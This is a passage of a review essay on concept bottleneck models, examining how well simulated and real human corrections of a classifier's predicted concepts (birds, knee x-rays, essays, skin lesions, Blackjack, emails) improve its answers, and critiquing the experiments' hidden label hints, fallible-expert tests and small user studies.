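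The gain may have come from hints about the correct class in the labels, which the control doesn't rule out. Shi and colleagues labelled the training pictures with an object detector that searched each picture only for concepts on the list for its true class. If they labelled the test pictures the same way, every concept they boosted came from the correct class's list, so the labels strongly hinted at the answer. Shuffling the labels would remove that hint along with their meaning.

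A side experiment on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, suggests that such hints can raise accuracy considerably. Deleting every concept that the detector had not searched for raised accuracy from 81.91% to 86.46%, although nobody had corrected a concept. By comparison, the mild boost had raised accuracy from 81.74% to 87.06%. The deletion did not help a variant of the model trained to treat unsearched concepts as unknown instead of absent, so the size of the effect depends on the training. Still, part of the gain from the boost may come from these hints rather than from better information about what the pictures show.

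*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one model describes a picture in words, any class names are removed, and a second model classifies the picture from the description alone. A user can therefore correct the system by editing a sentence. To simulate a correction, the researchers added the phrase most characteristic of the picture's true class to each caption. Accuracy rose from 41.7% to 55.5% on birds and from 60.6% to 72.8% on flowers. This confirms that the classifier responds to the text, but the phrase plainly hinted at the right answer because it was chosen using the true class, and the test did not check whether the picture showed the feature. The test covered only the 20 classes with the most errors in each dataset. It included pictures that the system had already classified correctly, but the results give only overall accuracy,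 so it is unknown how many correct answers became wrong.

Some tests can't detect when a correction turns a right answer wrong. Uyterlinde and colleagues corrected only images that their models had misclassified, and Shen and colleagues did the same with their news articles and reviews, so no right answers were at risk. This can be misleading. In the last row of the table, replacing all the values fixed 54.44% of the wrong answers, which would look like a success in a test on misclassified birds alone. Uyterlinde and colleagues also report that the model's confidence in its original wrong answer fell faster with their method. That is a sign that the model responds to corrections, but confidence can move from one wrong answer to another.

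### What the "true" labels record

The "true" labels in CUB are not fully reliable. Each original label came from a single crowdworker rather than a bird expert, and one worker might call a belly red while another called it reddish brown. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows were labeled as having black wings, they recorded black wings for every crow.

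A label can describe a feature that isn't visible in the photograph, such as the belly of a bird seen from behind. Koh and colleagues trained their models on such labels, but in the correction tests they used the dataset's records of which parts were visible and set hidden attributes to 0. This avoids giving the model information that no one could get from the picture, but it also codes the hidden belly as having none of the listed colours. Labels can also be wrong about visible features. If most photographs of a species show black males, a brown female is labelled "black" too, and an expert who entered "brown" would be counted as mistaken.

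A deeper problem with substituting these labels for an expert is that the program looks up a bird's "true" attributes by species, which is the answer the model is supposed to work out. Each group of attributes it fills in narrows down the possible species, and if no two species have the same list, the full list identifies the species. A person looking at the photograph has no such list unless she already knows the species, in which case she doesn't need the model. Per-species labels may also make concept realignment look more effective than it is. All birds of one species share a list, so a few true values make the rest much easier to predict than they would be if labels varied from bird to bird.

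The knee x-rays have labels for individual patients, but some of these also depend on the grade the model is supposed to predict. Radiologists had assessed eight of the ten features only in people who had a grade of at least 2 (on the original scale of 0 to 4) in either knee at some point in the study. For everyone else, the researchers filled in zeros. This is a reasonable guess, but a "true" value of zero sometimes reflects a low grade rather than a radiologist's judgement that the feature was absent. This could explain some of the improvement from replacing concepts.

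### The work left for an expert

Despite these weaknesses, the experiments show that in many models the answer responds properly to the concepts, so entering the true value for the right concept tends to improve the result. The results with shuffled and random concepts show that this improvement depends on what the concepts mean. If a model fails such a test, as the weakly supervised knee model did, there is little point in asking experts to correct it.

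A program that copies the true labels never has to find a mistake. On CUB, a person would have to pick out the four or so wrong attributes from 112 and then judge each one correctly from the photograph. If a policy chooses the concept for her, she still has to judge it, and most of the time the right response will be to leave the prediction alone. The experiments don't measure how well people find mistakes or judge concepts.

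Most of the values Koh and colleagues used to correct the knee model came from a single radiologist, and they took the results as a hint that one radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, but said that showing this would require more careful studies with people. The radiologists who supplied the labels had assessed the x-rays for a research dataset, and none of them had seen the model's predictions or had to decide which ones to challenge.

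## Experiments in which the simulated expert is wrong or unsure, or the input is unusual

Real experts make mistakes, are often unsure, and sometimes see pictures unlike any the model was trained on. Few experiments allow for this. Skirzyński and colleagues compared the artificial datasets in six other papers on concept-based models, and only one let researchers vary who made the corrections. In experiments that don't assume a perfect expert, corrections usually help much less and sometimes do far more harm than good.

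### Experts who are unsure

In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) first simulated uncertainty using CheXpert, a collection of chest x-rays labelled with 14 findings. They had models predict the label "no finding" from the other 13. Where the dataset marked a finding as uncertain, they entered 0.5. They then made the concept values further uncertain by an amount δ, which ran from 0 (fully certain) to 1 (random). They did the same with images of blended handwritten digits, whose sum the model had to predict.

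Models trained on labels that expressed no uncertainty performed poorly when corrections were uncertain. Even a little uncertainty significantly reduced the benefit of correction, both for CBMs and for concept embedding models (CEMs), which represent each concept with a list of numbers.

Some of this loss was unavoidable, because an uncertain correction contains less information than a certain one, and at δ = 1 it contains none. But some of it came from how the models were trained, since training on uncertain labels made the same corrections more useful. On the digits, CEMs trained with δ at 0.2 or 0.4 handled corrections with δ at 0.4 or 0.6 better than a CEM trained on certain labels. Too much uncertainty in training was harmful, presumably because a model can learn little about the concepts from nearly random labels. So letting an expert enter 0.75 instead of 1 only partly solves the problem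 of forced certainty, because the model must also have learned how to use such values.

Doubt expressed in words is also difficult to use because it must be converted into numbers for the model. The people who labelled CUB, the bird dataset, marked each judgement as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". Collins and colleagues tried different numbers for "probably", and the choice sometimes changed accuracy dramatically. A single mark also doesn't show which options are in doubt. Someone describing a beak may be certain that it isn't rounded but unsure whether it is dagger-shaped or pointed. When the researchers assumed that the doubt covered every option, corrections became substantially less useful.

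To avoid such guesswork, the researchers collected graded judgements directly from 89 crowdworkers, who each assessed all 28 groups of attributes for two birds. For each group, a worker ticked every plausible option and dragged a bar to show how likely each was. The researchers released the resulting 4,984 judgements as CUB-S. About half the photographs were ones that both CBMs and CEMs had repeatedly misclassified, so the collection is harder than CUB as a whole.

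Most workers seemed reasonably well calibrated, partly because they correctly entered zero for many rare features, such as purple feathers. But on average, their low probabilities were too low and their high ones too high, and the most common entries were 0 and 100. Collins and colleagues suggest that people rounded to 100 when a feature was very likely, and saved effort by ticking only a few options. People can therefore introduce false certainty even when the interface lets them express doubt. Some of the apparent error may not be real, though, because the researchers scored the judgements against species averages, so a correct description of an unusual bird could be marked as wrong.

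They then used these judgements to correct CEMs. In one test, a policy with access to the right answer set the order of corrections by selecting whichever concept would help most. Even then, some judgements turned a right answer into a wrong one. Training on uncertain labels reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it.

In a separate test with the original CUB labels, corrections worked much better when the researchers averaged all the annotators' labels for a species than when they used individual labels. Averaging removes individual mistakes, but the averaged labels also contain some information about the species, as the oracle labels did.

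### Experts who are wrong

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *REC-CBM*, tested both good and bad corrections on a model that grades students' writing. For essays in the ASAP 2.0 dataset, the model scores eight concepts from 1 to 5, including clarity of thesis and use of evidence, and then computes one of six grades. The researchers simulated teachers who replaced the model's concept scores with the true labels, random ones, or deliberately wrong ones. They measured accuracy as the share of pieces of writing that received the right grade.

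| Dataset | No corrections | True labels | Random labels | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 (essays) | 0.64 | about 0.70 | about 0.30 | about 0.30 |
| MOCHA (reading comprehension) | 0.72 | about 0.75 | about 0.28 | about 0.28 |
| Mohler (short answers on computer science) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.275 |

The figures for bad corrections come from replacing all eight concepts on ASAP 2.0, all seven on MOCHA and four of the eight on Mohler. The MOCHA row is best read separately from the others, because the model's accuracy on that dataset was at most 0.642 in the paper's main results.

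Zhao and colleagues take the contrast between good and bad corrections as evidence that the grade really depends on the concepts. It is good evidence of that, but it also means that a careless teacher can do much more harm than a careful one can do good. On ASAP 2.0, true labels added about 6 points and random ones removed about 34. Suppose a teacher enters all eight concepts perfectly for a share p of the essays and at random for the rest. Accuracy is then

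0.70·p + 0.30·(1 − p),

which is higher than 0.64 only if p is above 0.85. Real teachers would probably do less damage than this, since their mistakes are more likely to be off by one level than random.

The small gain from true labels is surprising, because the model had plenty of mistakes to correct. Depending on the language model underneath, it got between 57% and 66% of the concepts right on ASAP 2.0. Zhao and colleagues attribute the small gain partly to a layer that sits between the concept scores and the grade. This layer treats each score as a noisy measurement and shrinks it. In the simplest case, where the concepts are unrelated, it multiplies each score by

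V / (V + N),

where V is how much the concept's underlying value varies and N is the variance of the noise. If V is 0.04 and N is 0.01, the factor is 0.8. A teacher who raises a score from 0.5 to 1 then moves the number that reaches the grading step by only 0.4. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a deliberate trade, which gives up some of the benefit of corrections to protect the grade from errors in the model's own concept scores.

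Shrinking can't be the whole explanation, because the grading step learned its weights from the shrunken scores and could have scaled them back up. The paper's second reason seems more convincing. The grading step learned from predicted scores, which are averages over the possible levels, so exact labels differ slightly from anything it saw in training.

It is hard to limit the damage from a careless teacher without also limiting the benefit from a careful one. How far a correction moves the grade depends on the concept's total weight, after any shrinking, and that weight is the same for good and bad corrections, so lowering it would weaken both. Weakening only the bad corrections would require some information about how reliable the teacher is.

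### Asking only when the person is likely to be right

Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the model information of this kind. Their model learns from a record of one person's past judgements when to ask that person for help. It works in three steps:

1. Each concept has its own predictor, which can answer "present" or "absent" or hand the question over to the person.
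2. If the predictor hands over, the program puts the person's answer into the list of concepts, whether it is right or wrong.
3. A final predictor takes the completed list and either gives an answer or hands the whole case over.

Training aims to keep a simple total as low as possible. When a predictor answers for itself, it costs 1 if the answer is wrong and nothing if it is right. Handing over costs λ, which stands for the person's time, plus 1 if the person is wrong. (This λ has nothing to do with the one in joint training.) On average, then, handing over pays only if

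probability that the model is wrong > λ + probability that the person is wrong.

For example, suppose the model has a 30% chance of being wrong about a concept, the person has a 20% chance, and λ is 0.05. The expected loss is 0.25 if the model hands the concept over and 0.30 if it answers, so it should hand over. If λ rises to 0.15, the expected loss from handing over rises to 0.35, and the model should answer.

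This total is hard to minimise directly, so Pugnana and colleagues use a smoother substitute. It always rewards the predictor for giving the true value. It also rewards handing over, with weight 1 − λ, on training examples where the person was right, and answering instead of handing over, with weight λ, where the person was wrong. They prove that minimising the substitute also minimises the original total, as long as the predictors share no adjustable parts and errors in the final answer don't affect how the concepts are trained.

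The experiments tested the method on artificial data with simulated experts of varying accuracy. The table gives results for a version that could defer to the expert on concepts but not on the final answer. λ was 0.5 in the first row, which penalized asking the expert too heavily, and zero in the other rows.

| Simulated expert | Concepts handed over | Concept accuracy | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
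| Not consulted | 0% | 83.9% | 82.6% |
| 100% accurate | 100% | 100% | 90.9% |
| 80% accurate | 58.0% | 87.9% | 82.1% |
| 60% accurate | 3.1% | 82.9% | 82.9% |

The model learned to ignore the weakest expert almost completely, and so avoided the kind of collapse seen in the essay grader. The middle expert, at 80% accuracy, was less accurate than the model, but concept accuracy still rose by 4 points because the model queried the expert mainly about concepts it was likely to get wrong.

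But the better concepts did not lead to better answers, even though an expert of similar accuracy had improved the answers in the robot task. The concepts that improved here may have mattered little to the answer.

When the full model could also leave the final answer to the person, and the person was 80% accurate on both concepts and answers, the combined accuracy was 84.4%, slightly better than either the person or the model alone. However, this gain came with λ set to zero, which means there was no penalty for using the person's time.

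Pugnana and colleagues also tested the method on CUB, using the annotators' recorded doubts to simulate fallible answers about the concepts. Handing over concepts brought no advantage on this dataset. At low λ, the system almost always identified the species correctly, but only because it handed nearly every final answer to a simulated person who was never wrong, so we can learn little from that accuracy about the value of correcting concepts.

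In one photograph of a sparrow, the model handed over five of the 112 concepts to a person. They included the colour of the bird's underparts, which were partly hidden by grass, and of its back, which was barely visible. The model identified the species correctly only because of the person's answers. In two other examples, the person got a few of the handed-over concepts wrong, and these were also features that the photograph didn't show. A model that hands over only hard concepts will often hand over ones that nobody can judge from the picture.

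An important limitation is that the method won't consult the expert about a concept the model gets wrong if the model has learned to treat its own prediction as reliable. The expert then has no chance to correct the error. In an ordinary intervention, the expert can challenge any concept, including those the model predicts with high confidence. The simulated experts also made errors at a fixed rate. A doctor who is tired, or who is not the one in the training records, might have different weaknesses from those reflected in the training data.

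### Noisy pictures and leakage poisoning

Corrections can also fail when the expert is right. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) tested corrections on pictures unlike those in the models' training data. In the main test, "salt and pepper" noise turned random pixels very light or very dark. Other tests used blurring, lower resolution and distorted shapes.

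After every concept was replaced with its true value for both noisy and clean pictures, a plain CBM was equally accurate on the two, but a CEM remained significantly less accurate on the noisy ones.

The difference comes from what a correction replaces. In a plain CBM, the expert's 0 or 1 overwrites the only number the model has for that concept. Once she has corrected every concept, nothing from the noisy picture reaches the answer function. A CEM uses the picture to compute two lists of numbers for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and blends them according to how likely the concept is to be present. The expert's correction selects one of the two lists, but noise has already distorted both. The researchers call this leakage poisoning. It also affects other models with side channels, which let information about the picture bypass the concepts.

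Side channels can make a model more accurate when its concepts are incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues made a version of CUB with only a quarter of its concepts. On clean photographs and without corrections, a plain CBM identified 56.5% of the birds correctly and a CEM identified 74.4%. But when noise covered 5% of the pixels, the CEM's accuracy fell to 24.1%. Developers therefore have to choose between accuracy on familiar pictures and reliable responses to corrections on unusual ones.

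### A minimum standard for corrected models

To make the second aim precise, the same researchers propose a condition called bounded intervenability. Whatever the input looks like, and whichever concepts the expert has corrected, the model should do at least as well as an ideal guesser who knows only the corrected concepts. In symbols, for any set S of corrected concepts with true values c_S,

average of M(x, S, c_S)_y ≥ average of P(y | c_S).

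The left side is M(x, S, c_S)_y, the probability the corrected model assigns to the right answer y, averaged over the test inputs. The right side is the probability of y given only the corrected concepts, averaged over the real data. Suppose the corrected concepts narrow a bird down to two equally common species. Someone who knew only those concepts would be right half the time. The model should be right at least that often, however noisy the photograph, because it could match that accuracy by ignoring the photograph.

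Their remedy is a model called MixCEM, which reduces the influence of the side channel when the picture seems unfamiliar. It represents each concept by combining two parts. One part is fixed and the same for every picture, and the other, the residual, depends on the picture:

representation = fixed part + (1 − H(p)) × residual.

Here p is the predicted probability that the concept is present, and H(p) is its entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when p is 0.5. The model keeps about 92% of the residual when p is 0.99, 53% when p is 0.9, and none when p is 0.5. This works because models are much less certain about concepts in noisy pictures, as the researchers found. They also train MixCEM to give the right answer from the fixed parts alone when every concept has its true value, so that it can still make predictions without the residual.

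On clean pictures, MixCEM was about as accurate as a CEM, scoring 74.5% on the incomplete bird task and trailing by at most about 2 points on the others. With noise on 5% of the pixels and no corrections, it scored 29.7%, better than the CEM's 24.1% but still poor. Its gains were larger after corrections. On noisy animal pictures with only a tenth of the usual concepts, it improved on the CEM by up to about 48% and on IntCEM, a version of the CEM designed to respond better to corrections, by up to about 41%.

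MixCEM mostly met the minimum standard, which the researchers estimated with a network given only the corrected concepts. It fell short on CIFAR-10, a set of everyday images, and briefly on photographs of celebrities. The researchers attribute both shortfalls to unreliable concept labels, since a model had produced the CIFAR-10 labels and the celebrity labels were subjective. When some concepts were missing, corrections didn't always restore accuracy on noisy images to its level on clean ones.

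MixCEM depends on the model having high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. If its uncertainty is low, most of the residual gets through, along with any distortion. The experiments also assume that the expert knows the true value of every concept, however bad the picture. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues acknowledge that noise may make a concept unreadable for the expert too, in which case the expert can't correct it and the poisoning may persist.

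## Studies in which real people change the concepts

Few researchers have let real people change a model's concepts and measured the effect, and hardly any of those people were experts. Furby and colleagues recruited 12 dermatology clinicians and 104 Blackjack players, and Bogani and colleagues tested 705 members of the public. Barker, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Concept Models*, asked 30 people to choose which concepts a model should use. Of these 851 participants, 12 were clinicians, and only seven of the clinicians changed a concept.

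### Twelve dermatology clinicians

The clinicians worked with a model that scored 22 skin features, such as "plaque" and "scale". The model classified 88% of its usual test images correctly, but only seven of the ten photographs in the study. Six of the clinicians also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a photograph that most influenced the model.

The group made 120 diagnoses and moved sliders during 32 of them. Two people made almost 60 of the 93 changes, so the results largely describe how those two used the tool. Furby and colleagues counted a change as an error correction if the clinician moved the slider only once and left it within 0.1 of either end. By that definition, 48 changes were corrections, all made by people without saliency maps. The six people with maps made only 11 changes, all exploratory.

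The feature list mostly held steady or improved in both precision (the share of features marked present that really were) and recall (the share of features really present that were marked), but the model's diagnoses barely improved. The model was about as accurate after one to three changes as before, and it tended to get less accurate after more, although few photographs received more than three. The model had only two possible answers, so each of the 14 changes that altered its diagnosis either fixed an error or created one. Since accuracy barely changed, fixes and new errors must have been about equally common.

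Furby and colleagues suggest that the clinicians and the model relied on different features. That is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if errors had cancelled each other out until the clinician corrected one of them.

The clinicians' own diagnoses matter more than the model's. Clinicians who moved at least one slider were right 78.6% of the time (55 of 70 diagnoses), and those who moved none were right 78.0% of the time (39 of 50). Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in nearly half of such studies (p = 0.46). Clinicians with saliency maps did somewhat better than those without (81.7% against 75.0%), but the study was too small to rule out chance (p = 0.09). All 12 clinicians saw the model's diagnosis and its feature list, so it is unclear whether they would have done as well alone. They recognised 88% of the melanomas but only 68% of the benign growths, and mistaking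 a benign growth for a melanoma is safer than missing a melanoma.

Furby and colleagues also measured trust by how often the clinicians agreed with the model. When the clinicians left the sliders alone, they agreed with its diagnosis 81.8% of the time, well above its 70% accuracy on the photographs. When they moved a slider, they had agreed with its original diagnosis only 65.6% of the time. The researchers conclude that using the sliders brought trust into line with the model's true accuracy.

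This conclusion is doubtful because clinicians who already disagree with a diagnosis have more reason to use the sliders, so the disagreement may have caused the interventions. Agreeing with a model 70% of the time also doesn't show good judgement unless clinicians agree when the model is right, and the two groups' nearly equal accuracy is no evidence that they did.

### Blackjack and the trouble with measuring trust

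The Blackjack study had more people and a better comparison. Most players were university students or employees. Each played one game alone and then 14 with advice from a model, which identified concepts such as the total of the player's hand and the dealer's first card, then recommended a move. Furby and colleagues judged moves against a published strategy guide, so luck with the cards did not affect the scores. The players were in eight groups of 13. Four groups used an accurate model and four used a less accurate one. In each set of four, one group saw only the recommendation, another also saw the concepts, a third also had sliders for the concepts, and the fourth had all of these plus saliency maps.

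To make the weaker model, the researchers trained it on cards with an unusual design for aces and sevens, then tested it on ordinary cards. It got 96.4% of concepts right, compared with 99.8% for the accurate model, but recommended the right move only 81.3% of the time, compared with 98.9%. Small concept errors probably lowered move accuracy so much because most of the concepts are absent in any one hand, so a model can score well on concepts by correctly marking those absent, even if it misreads the one total that matters.

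At one point the paper gives the concept figures as the models' accuracy at choosing moves, which affects how to read the results on trust. Players agreed with the weaker model 74.6% of the time. That would show a serious lack of trust if the model chose the right move 96.4% of the time, which is its concept figure, but it is close to the right level for its actual move accuracy of 81.3%. The players with the accurate model did trust it too little, agreeing with it only 80.1% of the time.

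Twenty-three of the 52 players who had sliders used them. They made 243 changes, 29 of which altered the recommended move. About two thirds of the changes were to the weaker model. Players made changes less often as they got used to the tool, except where the model had got a concept wrong. In those cases they kept making about two changes per move, which suggests that they could recognise its mistakes.

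Players also agreed with the model more often after intervening. Across the about 60 moves on which someone used a slider, agreement rose from 76.7% with the original recommendation to 83.3% with the final one. Furby and colleagues interpret this as a rise in trust, and as over-trust where accuracy did not also rise. But agreement is a poor measure of trust when users can change the recommendation, because a player can adjust the concepts until the model recommends the move she already had in mind.

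The results for players with sliders but no saliency maps show why over-trust is hard to establish in this study. Players are counted as agreeing with the model if their move matches any recommendation it gave for that move.

| Model | Used the sliders? | Agreement with the model | Right moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | No | 78.8% | 86.6% |
| Accurate | Yes | 92.9% | 83.8% |
| Less accurate | No | 74.8% | 75.7% |
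| Less accurate | Yes | 76.2% | 84.3% |

With the accurate model, people who used the sliders agreed with it more but played no better. They can't have trusted its original advice too much, because always following it would have led to the right move almost every time. The problem was the revised advice, which became worse as players changed the model's concepts. A player who introduced an error and then followed the new recommendation was relying on her own mistake. The evidence for this is thin, because the 92.9% comes from only about 14 moves.

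With the weaker model, players who used the sliders made more correct moves, but across the whole study they did not do significantly better than players who had sliders and left them alone (p = 0.195). Just seeing the concepts did significantly improve play compared with seeing only the recommendation (p = 0.042). Every group also did better with a model than players had done without one, but the game without a model always came first, so practice could explain part of the gain.

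Bogani and colleagues also criticize both studies on other grounds. Sliders are an odd control for a concept like "the dealer's card is a 10", which is either true or false. Groups of 13 are small, and neither study had a group that worked without a model throughout. The clinicians' study also had no group that saw the concepts but couldn't change them, so it cannot separate the effect of intervening from the effect of seeing the list.

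### Emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues' own studies deal with most of these problems. One asked 363 people to classify emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and the other asked 342 people to tell Le Conte's sparrows from Savannah sparrows. Each person classified ten items and received no feedback. The model had got eight of the items right and two wrong. Each model used only six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds, which people could switch on or off with a click. The researchers divided participants among four levels of support.

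| Support from the model | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

On the email task, people did better with any of the three kinds of support than alone, but no kind was significantly better than another. On the bird task, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people working alone. Letting people change the concepts, rather than only see them, improved results by at most one point.

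Seeing the concepts helped people resist some of the model's mistakes. On emails that the model had misclassified, people who saw only its answer were right 55% of the time, while those who also saw its concepts, but couldn't change them, were right 68% of the time. Concepts helped less with misclassified birds. People who could change the concepts got 60% of these birds right, compared with roughly 69% for the unaided group, a figure inferred from that group's averages. The difference could be chance, but it fits the idea that a model's wrong answer misleads people even when they can inspect and change the concepts behind it.

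The two tasks differed more clearly in how accurate people were when they intervened. On emails, participants were right 82% of the time when they changed at least one concept and 83% when they changed none. On birds, the figures were 88% and 79%, a significant difference. Bogani and colleagues attribute the contrast to people already feeling fairly confident with emails, and to the concepts themselves, since whether an email has an "operational tone" is a matter of opinion while a striped chest is plainly visible.

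Their supplementary results suggest a simpler explanation is that correcting the email model's concepts could barely improve its accuracy. When the researchers gave the model the dataset's concept labels for 1,000 test emails, it classified 93% correctly, compared with 92.3% when it used its own predictions. Even perfect corrections would have raised its accuracy by less than one percentage point. The bird model, however, went from 81.4% to 100% on its test photographs when it received the true concepts. Because the two tasks differed in familiarity, clarity and room for improvement, it's impossible to tell from these studies how much each contributed.

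### Who chose to intervene

About a third of the people who could change concepts never did so (36% on emails and 35% on birds). When Bogani and colleagues left them out of the bird results, the group's accuracy rose from 83% to 86%. That was barely significantly better than the 79% accuracy of people who saw only the model's answer (p = 0.049). This comparison is the main evidence that changing concepts, as opposed to seeing them, improves people's decisions.

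The comparison is unfair because it sets the more active members of one group against everyone in another, including people who would have ignored the controls if they had been given them. People who click on features may also look more carefully at the bird. And the 86% was not significantly better than the 82% for people who saw the same concepts but couldn't change them (p = 0.71). This second comparison isolates the effect of intervening.

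Bogani and colleagues acknowledge the self-selection problem but argue that it can't explain everything, because excluding inactive people did not improve results as much on emails. The fuller results weaken this argument. With inactive people included, the odds of a right answer among people with changeable concepts were 1.65 times those of unaided people on emails and 1.98 times on birds. Excluding inactive people raised these ratios to 2.04 and 2.69, increases of about 24% and 36%. Much of the improvement on birds could therefore reflect who was left in the group.

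A comparison among people who intervened at least once is more convincing. Their odds of answering correctly were nearly three times as high when they changed a concept as when they didn't. Differences in diligence between people can't easily explain this, and the analysis also accounted for some photographs being harder than others. But people chose when to intervene, and they may have done so mainly when they could see a bird's features clearly and already knew what it was. To rule this out, researchers would have to choose at random the photographs on which people can change concepts.

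Lost participants also complicate the bird study. The researchers excluded 209 of the 551 people they recruited, mostly for failing attention checks. Of the 196 who failed one, 130 had worked without the model and only nine had been able to change its concepts. The unaided group therefore kept only its more careful members, which would, if anything, make the model look less helpful than it was. After the first 400 recruits, the researchers stopped assigning people entirely at random so that they could fill the depleted groups, but they got the same results when they analysed only those 400.

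### Confidence and trust

On birds, people working alone typically rated their confidence 3 out of 6, while people with changeable concepts typically rated theirs 4. People with changeable concepts also gave the highest rating more often, for about 1.5 of their ten answers compared with 1.0. Neither of the other two kinds of support raised typical confidence significantly above that of people working alone, but the three supported groups did not differ significantly from one another.

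On emails, people gave the top confidence rating to about a quarter of their answers with or without help, although help made them more accurate. The studies therefore show no sign that changing concepts inflates confidence in general. But the analysis did not separate right answers from wrong ones, so changing concepts could still inflate confidence in the cases that matter most, where the model is wrong and the user accepts its answer.

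Overall trust in the model, measured with eight questions after the task, was also similar in every group. But when the researchers excluded people who had never changed a concept, the remaining users were less inclined than people who saw only the answer to say that the system could do the task better than a novice. This happened in both studies, but it depends on the same selective comparison as the gain in accuracy. Seeing the model's mistakes may have made people sceptical, or sceptical people may have been more likely to try the controls.

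An exploratory analysis of the bird study gives some support to the first possibility. Two of the researchers checked each photograph for the six features and counted the ones the model had got wrong. These errors seemed to make people more likely to reject a correct answer when they could not change the concepts, but not when they could. The difference between the two groups was significant (p = 0.042), though the effect was not significant in either group alone. If the result holds up, one benefit of letting people correct concepts is that they are less likely to reject a correct answer because of a visible mistake.

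### Did people's changes improve the concept lists?

In a study by Bogani and colleagues, people changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the right ones on emails, and 33% and 5% on birds. They could evidently tell wrong concepts from right ones, but they left most of the wrong ones unchanged.

In the break-even condition for a fallible expert, h and r stand for these two rates and q for the share of concepts that are wrong. Rearranged, it means that changes improve the list only if

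q > r / (h + r).

The threshold is 0.09 / 0.31, or about 29%, for emails and 0.05 / 0.38, or about 13%, for birds. People who never touch the controls don't affect these thresholds, because they lower both rates in the same proportion.

The supplementary results give each model's precision and recall on its test set, which readers can use to estimate how many concepts were wrong before anyone intervened.

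| | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong concepts that people changed | 22% | 33% |
| Right concepts that people changed | 9% | 5% |
| Share that must be wrong for changes to help | 29% | 13% |
| Share wrong on the test set | about 10% | about 39% |
| Share wrong after changes at these rates | about 16% | about 29% |

By these figures, people would have made the email model's concept list worse and the bird model's list better. Their own answers likewise improved with intervention only in the bird task.

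The calculation is only an illustration, because the recorded rates include exploratory clicks. The instructions invited people to test how the model's answer would change, as well as to make the list match their own view. The items in the studies were also not typical of the test sets. For example, the researchers' own check found at most two wrong concepts out of six in any photograph that the model had classified correctly. If one in six was wrong on average, the share would be 17%, still slightly above the threshold for birds.

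It is also less clear what counts as "wrong" for the emails. Language models produced the dataset's concept labels, guided by experts' labels for some of the emails. When two of the researchers labelled the study's emails themselves, they agreed on only 74% of the concepts, compared with 90% for the birds. Some of the 9% of "right" email concepts that people changed may therefore have been reasonable disagreements. When a concept is vague enough for people to disagree like this, a correction may be neither accurate nor inaccurate.

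The dermatology model got about 91% of its concepts right on its test set. By the same arithmetic, clinicians would improve a list that accurate only if they were more than ten times as likely to change a wrong concept as a right one. The bird participants were between six and seven times as likely, and the email participants between two and three. The clinicians' changes left the list at least as accurate as before, so the clinicians may have been more selective than the bird and email participants, or the model may have made more mistakes than usual on the study's ten photographs.

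### Choosing which concepts count

A person who wants to correct a model must also decide which concepts to focus on. Barker and colleagues studied this decision separately from whether people judge concepts correctly. They built a classifier for the CUB birds that treats each of the 28 attribute groups as one concept and can work from any selection of them. During training, the program hid a random selection of the concepts and indicated which ones were hidden, so that the model could distinguish a hidden feature from one the bird lacks. Users can pick a different set without retraining the model.

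The researchers recruited 30 participants online. Each looked at 30 photographs and ticked every concept that seemed relevant to identifying the species. The model then classified each bird using its own predictions for those concepts. For every number of concepts chosen, the model was less accurate with people's selections than with the same number picked at random. It did far better when an algorithm chose the concepts. The algorithm started with all 28 and repeatedly dropped the one whose removal left the model least uncertain. Six concepts chosen this way gave 76.1% accuracy, slightly more than the 75.3% with all 28.

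People favoured general features such as shape and bill length. They rarely chose the colour of the nape or the underside of the tail, and some said they found such terms hard to understand. When several people saw the same photograph, their selections differed by 9.6 concepts on average.

This is a reason for caution about the simulated experiments, because if real users start with shape and bill length, their first few corrections may help less than random ones would. Barker and colleagues did not test that directly, since their participants chose concepts without changing any values and weren't asked which concepts would help the model. A feature that helps a person identify a bird can be useless to a classifier that predicts that feature badly. Barker and colleagues also note that participants weren't necessarily experts and that experts might choose differently. An ornithologist, for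 example, would know what a nape is and which species it distinguishes.

People may do better at correcting a model when they are the authority on the right answer. Furby and colleagues describe a recommender system by Mysore and colleagues (2023) that represents a reader's interests as a list of concepts. Editing the list improved the accuracy of its recommendations by 20–47%. Furby and colleagues contrast this with a study by Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in which people could tell an image classifier which part of a picture to use. Those people were right 72.7% of the time, compared with 73.6% for people who saw fixed predictions. Readers know their own interests better than any model can, an advantage people lack when naming an unfamiliar object.

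### The search for clinicians

Medical researchers have continued to build models that clinicians could correct, but most of their experiments still use a program in the clinician's place. *NeRD* (2026), for example, describes a system that diagnoses skin lesions and writes out its reasoning. In its "clinician intervention" experiment, the researchers replaced wrong statements about a lesion's features with the dataset's labels and had the model diagnose the lesion again. Accuracy rose from 80.8% to 85.8%, with an average of 2.26 corrections per case. The researchers intervened only in 73 cases where the model had misdiagnosed the lesion and misread at least one feature, so no correction could turn a right diagnosis into a wrong one.

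*Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) describes a similar test on cancer images. Replacing wrong concepts with true labels raised the AUC, the measure of how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, by 0.011 for masses, 0.034 for calcifications and 0.139 for lung nodules. The wide range suggests that a radiologist's time would be much more useful on some kinds of finding than on others. The researchers acknowledge that they assumed the wrong concepts were already known, and they leave tests with radiologists to future work.

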